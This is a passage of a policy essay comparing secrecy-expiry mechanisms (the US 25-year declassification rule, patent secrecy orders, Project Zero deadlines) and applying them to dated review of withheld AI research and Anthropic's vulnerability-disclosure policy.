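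The 64% figure supports critics of automatic release, because agencies had released information they were entitled to keep secret. The auditors traced much of this to the rule's early years, when agencies lacked trained staff and proper procedures. But even if the withdrawn records averaged ten pages each, they would amount to only about 0.03% of the billion pages declassified. Other sensitive records may have remained open to the public without anyone noticing.

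The agencies could take released files off the shelf, but they could not get back copies that researchers had already made or published. The auditors thought withdrawing a record could even make things worse by drawing attention to it. This fits the precautionary argument that publication is much harder to reverse than secrecy. After the audit, the agencies agreed to tell the public about future withdrawals and how many records they affected.

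### Who decides again

An expiry date alone does not make secrecy reversible. Patent secrecy orders expire after a year unless renewed, but agencies renew nearly all of them. Under the 25-year rule, by contrast, an agency has to persuade an outside reviewer before it can extend secrecy.

| Review | If nobody acts | Who can extend the secrecy | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy orders | The order expires after a year | The agency that asked for it | Agencies lifted 0.27% a year in 2020–24 |
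| Challenges by government staff | The information stays secret | The agency, subject to appeal | 17.5% succeeded in 2016 |
| Appeals from the public | The document stays secret | A panel from several agencies | By 2015 the panel had released at least part of about 75% of documents reviewed |
| The 25-year rule | The record loses its classification | The same panel, or the president | Over a billion pages declassified in about ten years |
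| Project Zero's deadlines | Project Zero publishes the flaw | Project Zero | 10 extensions in 2,103 cases |

These results measure different things, so they can't be ranked precisely. People also choose which documents to challenge or appeal, whereas the 25-year rule covers records whether or not anyone is interested in them.

Government staff with access to a secret can challenge its classification, but few do. Two military organisations made 622 of the Defense Department's 633 formal challenges in fiscal year 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The panel that hears appeals is more independent than the agency that created the secret. *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2009) argues from the panel's record that more people outside the original agency should have the power to declassify. But the panel can help only when someone appeals and it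 has time to hear the case.

Under the ordinary rules, someone who wants a document has to find out that it exists, ask for it and perhaps wait years for an appeal. The 25-year rule releases documents automatically unless the agency justifies keeping them secret. Officials also have less reason to fear blame, because nobody has to sign their name to each release.

The default matters most when there are too few reviewers to check every record. Suppose an agency has 10,000 old records, 200 of them dangerous, and its staff can review only 1,000. If records stay secret by default and the staff review a typical sample, they release 980 harmless records. The other 8,820 harmless records stay secret because nobody reviewed them.

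If records are released by default, the staff will spend their time on the 1,000 that seem most sensitive. Suppose these include 180 of the 200 dangerous records, which the staff withhold. The other 20 are released, along with all 9,800 harmless records. Automatic release is then better unless releasing a dangerous record does, on average, more than 441 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one (the 8,820 harmless records that would otherwise stay secret, divided by the 20 dangerous ones released).

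That condition is probably easy to meet for most 25-year-old diplomatic files, but it would be hard to meet for instructions on building a pandemic virus, which should stay secret by default.

### Dates for withheld AI research

In 2021 the Partnership on AI recommended that research leaders consider a project's possible consequences earlier, and that conferences and journals weigh them in peer review. These reviews happen before publication, so they can stop or delay a paper, but someone still has to revisit that decision later.

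Structured access can provide evidence for a later review, since a laboratory can watch how people use a model and gradually give more people access. It does not by itself force the laboratory to reconsider, as GPT-3 shows. The fixed release dates and regular risk assessments that Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed are closer to the 25-year rule.

Anthropic has committed to dates for disclosing software flaws that Claude discovers. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to publish the details of a flaw after 30 or 45 days even if nobody has fixed it. It can allow 14 more days when the software's maker is close to a fix, and longer in unusual circumstances or for "a compelling security-related reason". The policy doesn't cover Anthropic's own models or training methods.

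It is also doubtful that the policy would set a date for the cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic agrees a separate timetable for flaws that can be fixed only by changing a technical standard, and a weakness in a widely used cipher could easily be one of them.

Laboratories have made other dated commitments, but they were looser. OpenAI promised only a discussion in six months for GPT-2, and Anthropic promised only a report in 90 days for Project Glasswing. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers ends in publication, but its purpose is to keep research from competitors.

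Outside pressure can loosen secrecy even without an expiry date. In May 2026 Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality agreements that limited what its Project Glasswing partners could share about the flaws they found. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* says the partners had asked for the agreements. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing.

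### If the date comes and the danger remains

A secret may still be dangerous when its fixed disclosure date arrives. Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help. A working attack usually needs several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably manage without Project Zero's report. Makers also tend to release a fix soon after missing the deadline. Project Zero's argument is weaker now that AI has made it much easier to turn a description of a flaw into an attack.

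The argument is also specific to software. A deadline can push a software maker to remove the danger before the details come out, but nobody can patch a method for making a virus more contagious, or a set of model weights once people have copied them. For secrets like these, it is safer to set a date for reconsidering the decision than to schedule an automatic release.

Supporters of expiry dates can therefore allow exemptions, as long as the holder has to make a new case for each one. Project Zero allowed one for Spectre and Meltdown, and the 25-year rule allows them for informants' names. It is hard to keep exemptions from becoming routine. Project Zero has granted very few, but it has little reason to want more. Government agencies have sought more, and successive presidents have given them new grounds for claiming exemptions.

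A laboratory that withholds a training method is in a similar position to those agencies, because it may profit from the secrecy. An annual review would probably change little if the laboratory could renew the secrecy by repeating that the method was dangerous. Renewing it without reconsidering it would be harder if the laboratory had to show what it had learned since the last review, such as whether public models could already do the same thing, and if someone with no stake in its products judged those findings.

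An outside reviewer would need enough time to examine the research. If AI research stays secret until that review is done, a backlog like the appeals panel's would keep harmless results secret for years.
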